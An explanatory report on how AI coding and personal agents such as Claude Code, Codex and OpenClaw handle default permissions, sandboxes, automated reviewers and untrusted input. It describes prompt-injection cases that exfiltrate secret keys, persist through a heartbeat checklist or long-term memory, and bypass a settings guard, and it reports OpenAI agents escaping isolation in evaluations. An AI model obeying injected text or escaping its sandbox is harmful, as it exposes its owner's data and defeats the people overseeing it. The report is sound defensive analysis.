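# Default permissions and input trust in autonomous AI agents

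## What an agent may do unasked, and whose words it acts on

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can run a command, send an email or open a web page. A chatbot without tools only produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. Agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code remove that step when they write software and run it on the user's own machine. Agents therefore raise two old questions of computer security: what a program may do without asking, and whose instructions it should carry out.

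*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as work that a model does for a person "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". Most safeguards in current products apply at some point in that loop.

### The agent cycle

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model then produces either a reply to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a request to do something such as list the files in a folder. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model replies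 without a tool call, which can take hundreds of calls.

In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a user asks Claude Code to fix some failing tests. The model requests a test run, and the harness returns three failures. The model then requests two file reads, edits one of the files and reruns the tests, which pass. The agent made five tool calls in response to one sentence, and the user had not named any of them.

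Instructions, conversation, tool requests and tool results all accumulate in the context, the text that the model reads at each step. When the context nears its size limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. A condition that the user sets at the start, such as "ask me before you send anything", may therefore be lost. Anthropic advises users to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts with every request. This keeps the rule in the context, but it is still only text, and the model may not follow it.

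### Where something can stop a tool call

Firmer controls apply between the model's request and its execution. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets a tool run without approval, an ask rule requires confirmation and a deny rule blocks the tool. Anthropic documents the order of checks: the developer's own code, deny rules, ask rules, the session's general permission mode, allow rules and, if none of these decides the case, a request for approval. Because deny rules are checked before the permission mode, they hold even in bypass mode, where tool calls run with neither approval prompts nor an automated reviewer. Allow rules are checked after the mode and don't restrict it, so a developer who pre-approves only file reading and then switches on bypass mode gets an agent that can also edit files and run commands without approval.

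With an approval prompt, the agent waits for a person to approve or reject a single call. An automated reviewer is a separate model that makes this decision in the person's place. Codex's reviewer is called Auto-review, and Claude Code's auto mode works on the same idea. OpenAI says Auto-review grades each request by the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. The reviewer sees only calls that would otherwise need a person's approval. Actions inside the agent's sandbox go ahead without review.

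A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the Codex documentation, distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask. On a user's own machine, Codex by default has no network access and can write only in the active workspace. Unlike a sandbox, a permission rule may not restrict the programs that an agent runs. If a Claude Code user denies edits to a folder, for example, the rule blocks the agent's file tools and the shell commands that the harness recognises as writing there, but a script run by the agent can still open files in the folder and write to them. Anthropic directs users to operating-system enforcement to block such writes.

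Sandboxes also offer incomplete protection. The one in Codex covers its own command tool, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits, as Bolin notes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, describes how OpenAI's agents in internal evaluations escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenClaw, a personal agent that answers messages, and agents built like it often have less isolation because the model, its tools, its memory and its file access all share one trust domain, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026).

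When a control refuses a call, the refusal returns to the context like any other result, and the model typically tries another way or reports that it could not proceed. Any new attempt must be checked too. Security engineers call checking every request complete mediation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which one exception let an attack through. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but its allowlist of commands accepted without further checks included a common network utility. An instruction hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and send them out through that utility.

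### A stranger asks for an invoice

Suppose an email assistant can read its owner's inbox, search old messages and send new ones. Someone emails from an unfamiliar address and asks the assistant to forward last month's invoice from a supplier. Whether the assistant forwards it depends on four things.

**Default permission** is what the agent may do when the owner has changed no settings. If sending mail needs approval, the owner sees an invoice and the recipient's address before the agent sends it, but if sending is on the allowlist, the agent sends the invoice before the owner has seen it.

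**Proactive action** is action that a timer or an incoming event starts, without a request from the user. An owner who has just asked for an inbox summary is at the screen and can answer an approval prompt. If new mail triggers the assistant at three in the morning, nobody is there to answer, so the harness must hold the call, refuse it or let it through. Claude Code has a mode for unattended work that turns every approval prompt into a refusal. This is safe, but it will also block some tasks the owner wanted done.

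**Trust in inputs** concerns which text the agent treats as an instruction. When an email asks for an invoice, an assistant could report the request to its owner or carry it out. An owner who says "deal with my inbox" presumably wants some of these requests handled, which a flat rule against acting on email would prevent.

When a message bears the name of the owner's accountant, the agent has to establish both who sent it (authentication) and what that person may do (authorization). The real accountant may be entitled to supplier invoices but not to the owner's password resets. A stranger using the accountant's name should fail authentication, but only if something other than the message verifies the sender, since anyone can type a name. Verification is harder when the sender claims to be passing on the owner's instructions. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, imagines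 an email telling his assistant that he had said to ask it for his password-reset emails. Even perfect authentication of the sender would not establish that Willison had said this.

### Why the model cannot sort instructions from data

Training a model to ignore requests from strangers helps, but it can't guarantee that the model will ignore them, because of the way language models take in text.

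The invoice request is an attempt at indirect prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page, email, file or tool result. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated such attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion tools. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve it. Jailbreaking is a different problem, in which a user tries to persuade a model to ignore its own restrictions.

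A model receives its whole context, including the owner's request and the stranger's email, as one sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments that software cuts text into. The harness can label the parts. Codex, for example, marks each item as system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority. The model learns to give some labels more weight, but nothing in its construction stops it from acting on words under the wrong label. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers fixed it with queries that send the command and the typed value to the database separately, so the value can never run as a command. David C sees no equivalent for language models, where there is "only ever 'next token'".

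This protection is probabilistic, and an attacker can keep trying. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a monitor that correctly denies access 99% of the time still leaves 1% to exploit. Willison objects to commercial filters for the same reason, writing that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security.

How far better models could close the gap is still disputed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. Attackers have repeatedly beaten past defences without much extra effort, which supports the conjecture but does not prove it. The paper accepts that a more robust model reduces the burden on the other defences, but argues that security should not rest on the model alone.

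A second obstacle would remain even with a much better model, because an agent's job often includes following instructions it finds along the way, such as those in a tool's manual. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that sets out to summarise one entry in a software project's issue tracker, finds that the entry depends on another, and summarises both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and the scope of the change it makes. The invoice request is easy to judge by that standard, because a stranger wrote it and following it would send a private document outside. But judging requires reliable information about who wrote what, which is hard to recover once everything is in one text.

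### The confused deputy

If the assistant complies, it becomes what computer security has long called a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own rights on someone else's behalf. The stranger cannot open the owner's mailbox, but the assistant can. When it forwards the invoice, its login is valid and the action is permitted, so authentication and authorization both succeed. Those checks cover only the assistant, not the stranger who wanted the invoice.

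Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting their actions in ways that do not depend on a model. He passes on a simple rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's text. A stranger may write to the owner but may not search the owner's mail, so an assistant reading the stranger's message may not search it either. This rule would block much of what makes an email assistant useful, which is reading a question from one person and looking up the answer somewhere that person cannot see.

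### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison proposed a cruder test that an owner can apply without knowing how the model works. The test is whether an agent has all three parts of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. He argues that an attacker can easily trick such an agent into fetching private data and sending it out.

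Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a rule for developers. Until research allows agents to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the three properties in a session. If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check must supervise it. The limit applies per session because the attacker's text stays in the context once the agent has read it.

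| Willison's element | Meta's property | The email assistant without it |
|---|---|---|
| "Exposure to untrusted content" | [A] "process untrustworthy inputs" | reads mail from approved senders only |
| "Access to your private data" | [B] "access to sensitive systems or private data" | sees the new message but not the stored mailbox |
| "The ability to externally communicate" | [C] "change state or communicate externally" | drafts a reply, and sends it only to approved recipients or after the owner has checked it |

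An injection attack can steal data only if the malicious text reaches the model, the model can access something worth stealing, and the data has a way out. For example, a stranger's email telling an assistant to forward an invoice fails if the assistant never reads the email, has no access to the mailbox holding the invoice, or cannot send mail on its own. Blocking any one of these steps prevents the theft even if the model doesn't recognise the attack.

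Willison's formulation is about data theft, while Meta's third property also includes changes of state, so it covers an injected instruction to delete the mailbox. Meta's version depends heavily on what counts as "sensitive", because an agent with properties A and C is low-risk only if nothing it can alter matters much. Meta lists harms that the rule does not cover, including spam, excessive privileges and the agent's own mistakes.

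Each removal is also harder than it looks in the table. Restricting the assistant to approved senders brings back the problem of authenticating them, and an approved colleague can forward a stranger's text in good faith. Outward channels are easy to overlook. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac application in which a web page or document planted instructions in the app's long-term memory, and the app then sent out the user's later conversations through the web address of an invisible image. Having the owner check each draft works only if the owner reads it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites earlier research in which people overwhelmed by prompts granted too much permission.

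### What each kind of evidence can establish

Product documentation shows which settings a vendor intends. But it goes out of date quickly (Anthropic ties some permission behaviours to particular version numbers of Claude Code), and it cannot reveal defects the vendor has missed, such as the network utility on the allowlist. Outsiders have limited means of checking it. Michael and Roesner had to infer the rules of five closed-source commercial agents from how the agents behaved.

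Attack tests and staged trials show that a failure is possible under stated conditions. Their usual measure, the attack success rate, is the share of attempts that made the agent do what the attacker wanted. It varies with the attacker's persistence and the agent's tools, and it doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter such attacks. Measuring frequency requires usage records, which can show how many people leave approval prompts on or how often agents act on a timer. These records are less useful for identifying harm, because a stolen invoice may look like any other forwarded email in a log. Incidents show actual harm, and investigators can sometimes trace which safeguard failed. But the public learns only of incidents that someone noticed and chose to report, so counting them doesn't show how often they happen.

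## OpenClaw's documented defaults and what security analysts say of them

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people install on their own computer or server and talk to through WhatsApp, Telegram and other messaging apps. It can manage a calendar, operate a web browser and run system commands. Peter Steinberger, a software developer, released it in late 2025, and it was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the security company HiddenLayer, ranks it among the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. Many other 2026 analyses of personal agents also use it as their example. Its code and settings are public, so analysts can look up the kind of permission rule that Michael and Roesner had to infer for closed-source agents.

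OpenClaw's central component is the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the owner's machine. It receives messages from the chat apps, passes them to a language model and carries out the model's tool calls, so it acts as the harness. It can also run commands on other devices the owner has connected, which OpenClaw calls nodes. Commands normally run with the rights of the account that started the gateway. On a personal laptop, that account can usually open the owner's documents and saved logins.

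### Commands run without a prompt

Two settings decide what happens when the model tries to run a command on the owner's machine. The first, called security, can refuse every command (deny), run only listed commands (allowlist) or run anything (full). The second, called ask, sets when a person must approve a command: never (off), when the command is missing from the allowlist (on-miss) or every time (always). *Exec approvals*, part of OpenClaw's current documentation, lists the defaults as full and off for the gateway machine and its nodes. A new installation therefore starts in bypass mode, where ordinary commands run without a prompt. If a prompt is required and nobody can answer it, OpenClaw refuses the command, but this rarely matters while ask is off.

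Sandboxing is off by default, so tools run directly on the host unless the owner turns it on. When it is on, the gateway stays on the host and the tools run in a sandbox, by default a Docker container, which cannot access the agent's workspace folder unless the owner allows it. OpenClaw describes this as an imperfect boundary that still limits the damage "when the model does something dumb". Confining the file tools to the workspace is also optional, and McCauley and colleagues found that only a sentence in the model's general instructions discouraged it from opening files elsewhere.

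### How the command default changed

OpenClaw's security documentation from May 2026 gives the default for command execution as full access without prompts. Two months earlier, a user writing as Retrorom wrote in *Securing Your OpenClaw Gateway* that command execution "is denied by default", but he was describing a hardened configuration that he recommended owners paste into their settings file. The May documentation contains the same configuration and distinguishes it from the product's own default. The guide is therefore no evidence that OpenClaw shipped with commands blocked in March.

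The documented default did loosen, however, from the strictest setting to the loosest. An early code change that OpenClaw labelled a fix moved the security setting for the gateway and nodes from deny to allowlist, with a prompt for unlisted commands. OpenClaw then announced full access with no prompts, which it called "YOLO mode", in its 2026.4.2 release notes from early April.

The practical change was probably smaller. Older versions sent commands to the sandbox by default, but the sandbox was also off by default. OpenClaw's earlier documentation warned that, with the sandbox off, commands ran directly on the gateway host and needed no approval. A software package from late February contains the same passage. An owner who had never opened the settings would therefore have seen no prompts in February either, as McCauley and colleagues reported on 3 February. The users most likely to have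 lost a prompt in April had explicitly directed commands to the gateway or a node but left the approval policy unset.

By the end of May, OpenClaw had a middle option. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* called running without prompts "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use" and introduced an automated reviewer called auto mode. A command on the allowlist runs at once. For any other command, OpenClaw sends a second model the command, its arguments, the folder, the names of environment variables and some technical analysis. This reviewer can approve one low-risk run, and uncertain or riskier cases go to a person.

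The packet, as the post describes it, does not include the owner's request, so OpenClaw's reviewer has to judge mostly from the command itself. OpenAI's Auto-review considers the user's intent, so it can in principle notice a harmless-looking command that the user never wanted. An advantage of OpenClaw's narrower view is that an attacker's text elsewhere in the conversation doesn't reach the reviewer, although the attacker may still influence the wording of the command. According to the post, the reviewer is instructed to treat that wording as untrusted.

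OpenClaw's makers said they would consider auto mode as a future default but were "not changing the default today". The current documentation still lists "full" and "off" as the defaults, though it advises owners to prefer allowlists when possible. OpenClaw's September documentation adds that a business has to configure stricter settings itself.

### Pairing controls who may speak

By default, when a stranger messages the assistant on a channel such as WhatsApp, OpenClaw replies with a short code and ignores the message until the owner approves the code. The code expires after an hour, and each channel can hold at most three pending requests. Owners can replace this pairing step with a fixed list of senders, accept messages from anyone, or turn direct messages off.

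Pairing happens in the gateway's code before the model reads the message, so a stranger can't write a message that gets the model to skip it. The gateway identifies people by their messaging accounts, so anyone who takes over an approved friend's account inherits the friend's access. A stranger who copies the friend's display name shouldn't get that access, because OpenClaw classes matching people by name as a dangerous setting and leaves it off by default.

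According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority to use them. If an owner approves a friend who wants to arrange dinner, the friend could also ask the agent to read a private file or run a command, and under the default settings only a refusal by the model would prevent it. OpenClaw reserves a few tools for the owner, including those that change the gateway's configuration and schedule jobs, but it does not give each sender separate file and command permissions.

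By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages in one session, so the assistant remembers a conversation when the owner moves from one app to another. Its command-line setup changes this to a separate session for each sender and channel. This keeps one friend's messages out of another's conversation, but both friends still talk to an agent with the same access to the machine.

### Unapproved people's words still reach the model

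OpenClaw checks whether a sender may trigger the agent, then decides separately how much surrounding text to include. The setting for that text, context visibility, defaults to "all", so OpenClaw passes quoted messages, thread history and forwarded details to the model as received, even if their authors are not on the allowlist. For example, if an approved colleague in a group chat replies to a stranger's message and asks the assistant to deal with it, the stranger's quoted message also reaches the model.

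The colleague's request may make no sense without the quotation, so there is good reason to include it. But the stranger's words then enter the context without any check on the stranger. An owner can filter out all text from unapproved senders, or all of it except one explicitly quoted reply. The April release applied allowlist filtering to Slack threads, but the May documentation still listed "all" as the general default. The makers treat a report that such text reaches the model as a suggestion for hardening, and call it a security flaw only with proof that someone bypassed a documented boundary.

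OpenClaw wraps text from sources such as web pages, emails and attached documents in markers that label it as untrusted external content. It also removes from this text the special role markers that some self-hosted models use. Otherwise, a web page might be able to forge the start of a system message, and the model might give the page's text the priority reserved for system instructions.

In February, McCauley and colleagues found that the labels covered only certain sources, including Gmail, webhooks (automatic messages from other services) and the page-fetching tool. OpenClaw removed exact copies of its own markers from incoming text but missed close imitations. They showed that a page with imitation markers could get the model to ignore the user's request and run code. The May documentation describes wider coverage, with OpenClaw removing role markers from file and web tool content as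 well as incoming chat messages, and labeling text extracted from attachments.

Even a complete set of labels leaves the decision to the model. OpenClaw's documentation acknowledges this, stating that prompt injection "is not solved" and that system prompt instructions are only soft guidance. For firm enforcement, it points to tool restrictions, approvals, sandboxing and sender lists. With default settings, only sender lists are in force for most commands.

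### Heartbeats act on a timer

OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), documentation from January, gives a default interval of 30 minutes between heartbeats, the agent's periodic background turns. The standard prompt tells the model to read a checklist file if there is one, consider outstanding tasks and sometimes check on its owner during the day. Builderforce's adapted version of the documentation gives an interval of one hour when the owner uses certain Anthropic login methods.

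The gateway sends the heartbeat prompt as a user message, so the model receives it in the same form as a request from the owner. The heartbeat turn runs in the main session. If that session also holds the day's direct messages, something the agent read in the afternoon can still be in its context when the timer starts a turn at night.

The checklist is stored in the workspace, where the agent can edit it. If the owner asks for a reminder, the agent can add a line and read it at the next heartbeat. Anyone else who gets the agent to add a line can plant an instruction the same way. With full command access and no approval prompts, the agent can then act on it while the owner is asleep.

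OpenClaw handles unattended work more carefully for owners who have turned on approval prompts, which the default settings never produce. If a scheduled job needs approval on the gateway machine, it waits for a decision when an approval app is connected, and OpenClaw refuses the request immediately when none is. Choosing "Always allow" permits one exact command in that job, in the same folder and environment, and any substantial edit to the job cancels the permission. This would let a nightly backup run without letting the agent run anything else at night.

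### Skills and plugins inherit broad rights

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with programs, that tells the agent how to do a particular job. A plugin is code that extends the gateway and runs inside its process, so the operating system gives it the same rights as the gateway. OpenClaw advises owners to install plugins only from sources they trust and to treat skill folders as trusted code.

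Since version 2026.3.31, OpenClaw (2026) has by default blocked an installation when its built-in scan reports a critical problem or fails to run. Scanning code for dangerous operations is less useful against a skill's written instructions, since whoever writes the skill can use ordinary English to tell the agent to copy a file somewhere. McCauley and colleagues noted in February that anyone with a GitHub account could publish to ClawHub, the public collection of skills, and that nothing distinguished a service's official skill from a bad or malicious one.

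Skills can also affect the command allowlist through an optional setting that treats programs known skills refer to as already allowed on nodes. With this setting on, an owner who has replaced full access with an allowlist could permit another program just by installing a skill. OpenClaw recommends turning the setting off if the owner wants to approve each program by hand. Changes to a skill can also take effect on the agent's next turn, so the agent may later use different text from what the owner read before installing the skill.

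### From one owner to a trusted team

Every setting above depends on who OpenClaw expects to use the gateway. In February 2026, OpenClaw described a personal assistant with one trusted operator, who might run several agents. The May documentation called this a single-user model. By September, OpenClaw also supported "a team whose members trust each other".

The May documentation already allowed a company team to share an agent, but only as an exception, and only if all its users belonged to the same trust boundary and the agent did only business work. The makers also told the company to use a dedicated machine or container and to keep personal accounts off it. The September documentation included teams whose members trust each other in the normal scope. In both versions, the makers told people who might attack each other to run separate gateways, ideally under separate accounts or on separate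 machines.

In May, the tools for looking up conversations could by default reach only the current session and any sessions it had started. By September, an agent with tools and no sandbox could by default list, search and read every agent's sessions on the gateway, including other users' transcripts, and send messages to those sessions. This is consistent with the rule that everyone on a gateway trusts everyone else, but an attacker who takes over one agent through an injected instruction can reach more private material than under the May default. Owners can narrow both settings.

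Another September default lets a new node join without manual approval after the gateway has connected to it and confirmed its cryptographic key. That key must already be under the operator's account on a machine the operator controls. This check provides much better evidence than a name or network address, and the automatic approval covers only a basic node role. The default seems easier to defend than the one allowing unrestricted commands, although both remove a question the owner would otherwise have to answer.

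### HiddenLayer's attack on the February design

McCauley and colleagues showed how several of these defaults combine. They hid instructions in a web page and asked OpenClaw to summarise it. The model followed the instructions and ran a script from the researchers' server. OpenClaw did not ask the user for approval or run the script in a sandbox.

The script added instructions to the heartbeat checklist, which OpenClaw inserted into the model's general instructions at the start of each new chat. At every heartbeat, the agent then contacted the researchers' server and carried out whatever task it found there. The researchers used this to make the agent send them the user's stored keys for other services. In a separate demonstration, injected text changed the agent's long-term memory, and the agent then wrote in capital letters in every conversation. This was harmless in itself, but it showed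 that outside text could change the agent's behaviour after the original conversation had ended.

McCauley and colleagues argue that OpenClaw leaves almost every important security decision to the model. The model decides whether to read a file or run a command, and untrusted text can influence both decisions. This fits the single trust domain that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* describes. If an attacker controls the model's next action, no separate component has to approve that action before it affects the machine.

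The demonstrations support part of this argument well by showing that, in the tested version, a web page could lead to a command on the host and a lasting change to the agent's instructions. The documentation independently confirms that the prompts are missing and the sandbox is optional. However, McCauley and colleagues report no success rate, so an owner can't infer from their demonstration how likely a given malicious page is to work. Tests with repeated attacks, covered later, address that question.

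Their general claim about the model also needs qualifying, because OpenClaw checks unknown senders and connections to the gateway in ordinary code, independently of the model. The model makes most of the decisions after a message or page has entered its context. The statement that OpenClaw "never requests user approval" matches the February defaults, but the documentation from that month already included approval settings for commands sent explicitly to the gateway or a node.

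Some of the proposed remedies are backed by reasoning but not by tests. McCauley and colleagues expect approval prompts to reduce the risk significantly, but they did not test whether users notice a bad command. They also recommend separating what the agent can change from what it must obey. Operating systems use a related rule, often called "write xor execute", under which a program cannot both alter a piece of memory and run it as code. Under the proposed separation, OpenClaw's agent could no longer rewrite its own general instructions, skills or heartbeat checklist without the owner's approval. This would have stopped the demonstrated attack from persisting in the checklist, but it would not have stopped the first script from running.

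They found a bug in the settings screen that could mislead even careful owners. If an owner had never set the web-fetching option, the screen showed the tool as disabled even though it was on.

### The makers' reply

OpenClaw's makers call unrestricted command execution for a trusted single operator "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". They say they usually close prompt injection reports without action unless the attack bypasses a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. They treat reports that assume hostile users share one gateway the same way, because they don't support that arrangement.

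This is a coherent way to sort bug reports. A maintainer can repair a sandbox that fails to contain a program. But if the owner has allowed every command, an injected instruction bypasses no command restriction, and no particular line of code has failed. The documentation also warns owners to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model and to limit what the model could then do, an approach it summarises as "Model last".

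But sorting reports this way means that loosening a default can reduce the number of reportable vulnerabilities while increasing the owner's risk. If a malicious email gets a sandboxed agent to run a command on the host, the makers can treat the escape as a vulnerability, but they regard the same outcome as expected behaviour when sandboxing is off.

OpenClaw's makers do accept injection reports when a guard fails. *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc*, an entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in the tool agents use to change the gateway's configuration. OpenClaw kept a list of sensitive settings the model was not allowed to change, but the list omitted several, including sandbox policy and authentication. An injected instruction could make the model change these permanently. OpenClaw rated the flaw medium severity and blocked more settings in version 2026.4.20.

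Listing forbidden settings worked poorly, because the agent could still change any setting left off the list. A second advisory, OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), records a high-severity flaw in the same guard. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.4.23 by instead listing the few settings the agent may change and refusing changes to all others. The advisory rates the flaw as high severity because the model "is not a trusted principal", meaning that it may not be trustworthy even when it acts for a trustworthy owner.

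That statement is difficult to reconcile with the command default, which gives the model much of an operator's power even though OpenClaw does not trust it as an operator. The trust model treats anyone who can modify the gateway's configuration files as a trusted operator. An unsandboxed agent that can run any command under the gateway's account can ordinarily modify those files. The repaired tool blocks one way to change the settings, but the agent could still change them with a shell command.

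Convenience is a better reason to turn off approval prompts than to turn off sandboxing. Frequent prompts can tire people into approving too much, whereas a sandbox can limit an agent without interrupting anyone. However, a personal assistant is often useful because it can reach the owner's files and applications, and with a sandbox the owner would have to choose which of these to make available. That inconvenience may justify making the sandbox optional for some users, but prompt fatigue alone does not.

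### A single owner and a stranger's email

Suppose one person uses OpenClaw alone, with pairing on and the gateway closed to the network. She connects her mailbox and asks it to summarize new messages. One email from a stranger contains instructions to copy private files to an outside server.

The stranger does not need to pair with the assistant, because pairing applies to people who message it directly, and here the agent fetches the email while working for its owner. OpenClaw labels the text as untrusted, and the model may well ignore the instructions in it. If the model follows them, the command runs without an approval prompt and with the owner's access to the machine. Pairing, labelling and command execution would all have worked as documented, so under the makers' rule the attack would normally count as prompt injection that bypassed no boundary.

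Having a single trusted owner does not remove the risk of prompt injection. According to the prompt injection section of the May documentation, an attack can succeed "even if only you can message the bot" because the content the agent reads may carry instructions. A single trusted owner does remove the danger that a second user will abuse the agent's authority, so the defaults make sense for someone who uses OpenClaw only on files she wrote herself. Once the agent also reads strangers' email, it has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two.

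The hardened configuration in the May documentation addresses much of this exposure:

| What the setting controls | Default | Hardened baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Commands on the host | run without approval | refused |
| File tools | can reach beyond the workspace | unavailable |
| Tools that change settings or schedule jobs | available to the owner | unavailable |
| Direct messages | one shared session, though command-line setup separates senders | separate session for each sender and channel |
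| Unknown senders | must pair | must pair |
| Connections to the gateway | same machine only, with authentication | same machine only, with authentication |

With these settings, an instruction in the stranger's email can't make the agent run a program or open a file through its file tools. The agent can still handle messages, and Retrorom says the messaging profile also includes web search and page fetching. An attacker might therefore still obtain information from the conversation, such as a private detail in another email the agent had just read. The settings also make the assistant much less capable, since it can no longer organise files or write and run a script.

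Owners can easily mistake a weaker configuration for this one. The same documentation offers a shorter "secure baseline" that keeps the gateway private, requires pairing and makes the agent wait for a mention in group chats. The accompanying text tells owners to add a sandbox and deny dangerous tools if they also want safer command execution, but someone who copies only the settings will still have an agent that runs commands on the host without asking.

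OpenClaw suggests that owners who want to keep a powerful main agent give untrusted material, such as email, to a second agent with read-only tools or none at all. The second agent passes a summary to the main agent, so a malicious instruction in an email reaches a model that cannot run the requested command. The protection is incomplete because an attacker who influences the second agent can also influence its summary, and the main agent may act on that summary.

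## Default permissions in commercial agents

OpenClaw runs commands without approval unless its owner changes the settings. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell agents that act on people's files and accounts, but the default permissions differ between products, and sometimes between two ways of starting the same product. The defaults also change quickly. During 2026 Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's approval prompts with an automated reviewer, first on its Pro, Max and Team plans and later for business customers.

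The table lists what each product does with its default settings. The two Claude Code rows follow Anthropic's current documentation. The other rows come mainly from Michael and Roesner, who tested five agents between late May and early June. The file and network limits for Codex come from OpenAI's documentation.

| Product | Date | Does without asking | Needs approval for | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
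| Claude Code in a terminal or VS Code | November 2026 | reads files, edits the working folder | most shell commands and network requests | automated reviewer |
| Claude Code started by a script | November 2026 | reads the working folder, runs read-only commands | edits and other commands | the developer, in advance |
| Claude chatbot | May–June 2026 | some actions marked "Needs approval", such as drafting an email | other actions with that mark | the user, sometimes a model |
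| Claude Cowork | May–June 2026 | uses file access the user has already granted in that session | new file access, such as deletion | the user |
| ChatGPT chat mode | May–June 2026 | nothing that a permission setting covers | every action that one covers | the user |
| ChatGPT agent mode | May–June 2026 | acts in a remote browser, including in Gmail | no setting available | no user approval |
| Codex | May–June 2026 | writes in the workspace, without network access | actions beyond those limits | the user |

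The rows for the Claude chatbot and Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, describe the products as they were in spring. Anthropic has since announced auto mode as the default in most of its apps, so new users may see different behaviour.

### How Claude Code's default changed

Claude Code originally required approval for every file write and shell command. On March 24, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in which an automated reviewer makes these decisions. It began as a research preview for Team plan customers. In early June, Anthropic (2026) offered it to customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. By July 10 it was available to every Claude Code user, though users still had to turn it on.

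Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Anthropic cited users' 97% acceptance rate for permission prompts as evidence that many approve them by reflex, though it conceded that most prompts probably concern safe commands. It also cited its own safety tests, including a study with 1,053 paid testers that a later section covers.

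Productivity was another reason. Anthropic reported that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). This is weak evidence that the mode caused the increase, because auto mode was still optional at the time and the busiest developers may have been the most likely to adopt it.

Enterprise customers and developers who pay for Claude through its programming interface (API) kept the old default at first so that administrators could review the change. Anthropic planned to include them within about a month, but it took about seven weeks. On September 28, Anthropic made auto mode the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider, so Enterprise developers now start in it unless their company has set another mode. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health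 privacy law, still start in Manual mode, which uses approval prompts.

Outdated descriptions of the default are still in circulation. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* documentation, for example, lists Manual as the starting mode for Enterprise plans and API keys, which was correct in August but no longer correct by October.

A developer can run Claude Code unattended from a script, using the command `claude -p` or a software library called the Agent SDK. On September 29, Anthropic also made auto mode the starting mode for some of these runs, those that went through another cloud provider or had usage reporting turned off. It reversed the change on October 16 without giving a reason in the release notes. Scripted runs now start in Manual mode, and Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval unless the developer has allowed it in advance or supplied code to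 decide.

On October 22, Anthropic updated its August announcement to say that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators will receive an email before their organisations switch, but Anthropic gave no date for the switch.

Users who had already chosen a different mode keep it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch. Everyone else sees a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode. The change therefore mostly affects people who never chose a mode, who are probably also the least likely to know what the old prompts protected them from.

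### What auto mode lets through

The next table compares the old and new defaults by type of action, using the rules that Anthropic documents.

| Type of action | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | runs in the working folder | runs, with one question before the first read outside the working folder |
| Editing files | asks | runs in the working folder, except for protected files |
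| Shell commands | asks, except for read-only commands | reviewer decides on most |
| Network access | asks | reviewer allows read-only web requests and blocks uploads of sensitive data |
| Publishing code | asks | reviewer allows ordinary pushes to the current repository and blocks forced ones |
| Writing to other people | asks | reviewer blocks sensitive details that the user did not authorise for that recipient |
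| Work with nobody present | refuses what it would otherwise ask about | reviewer decides |

Reading is the least restricted of these actions. File reads don't go to the reviewer. The first time Claude opens a file outside the working folder, the user gets a permission prompt, and one option allows all later reads of that kind. In scripted runs and background sessions, the reads go ahead without a prompt.

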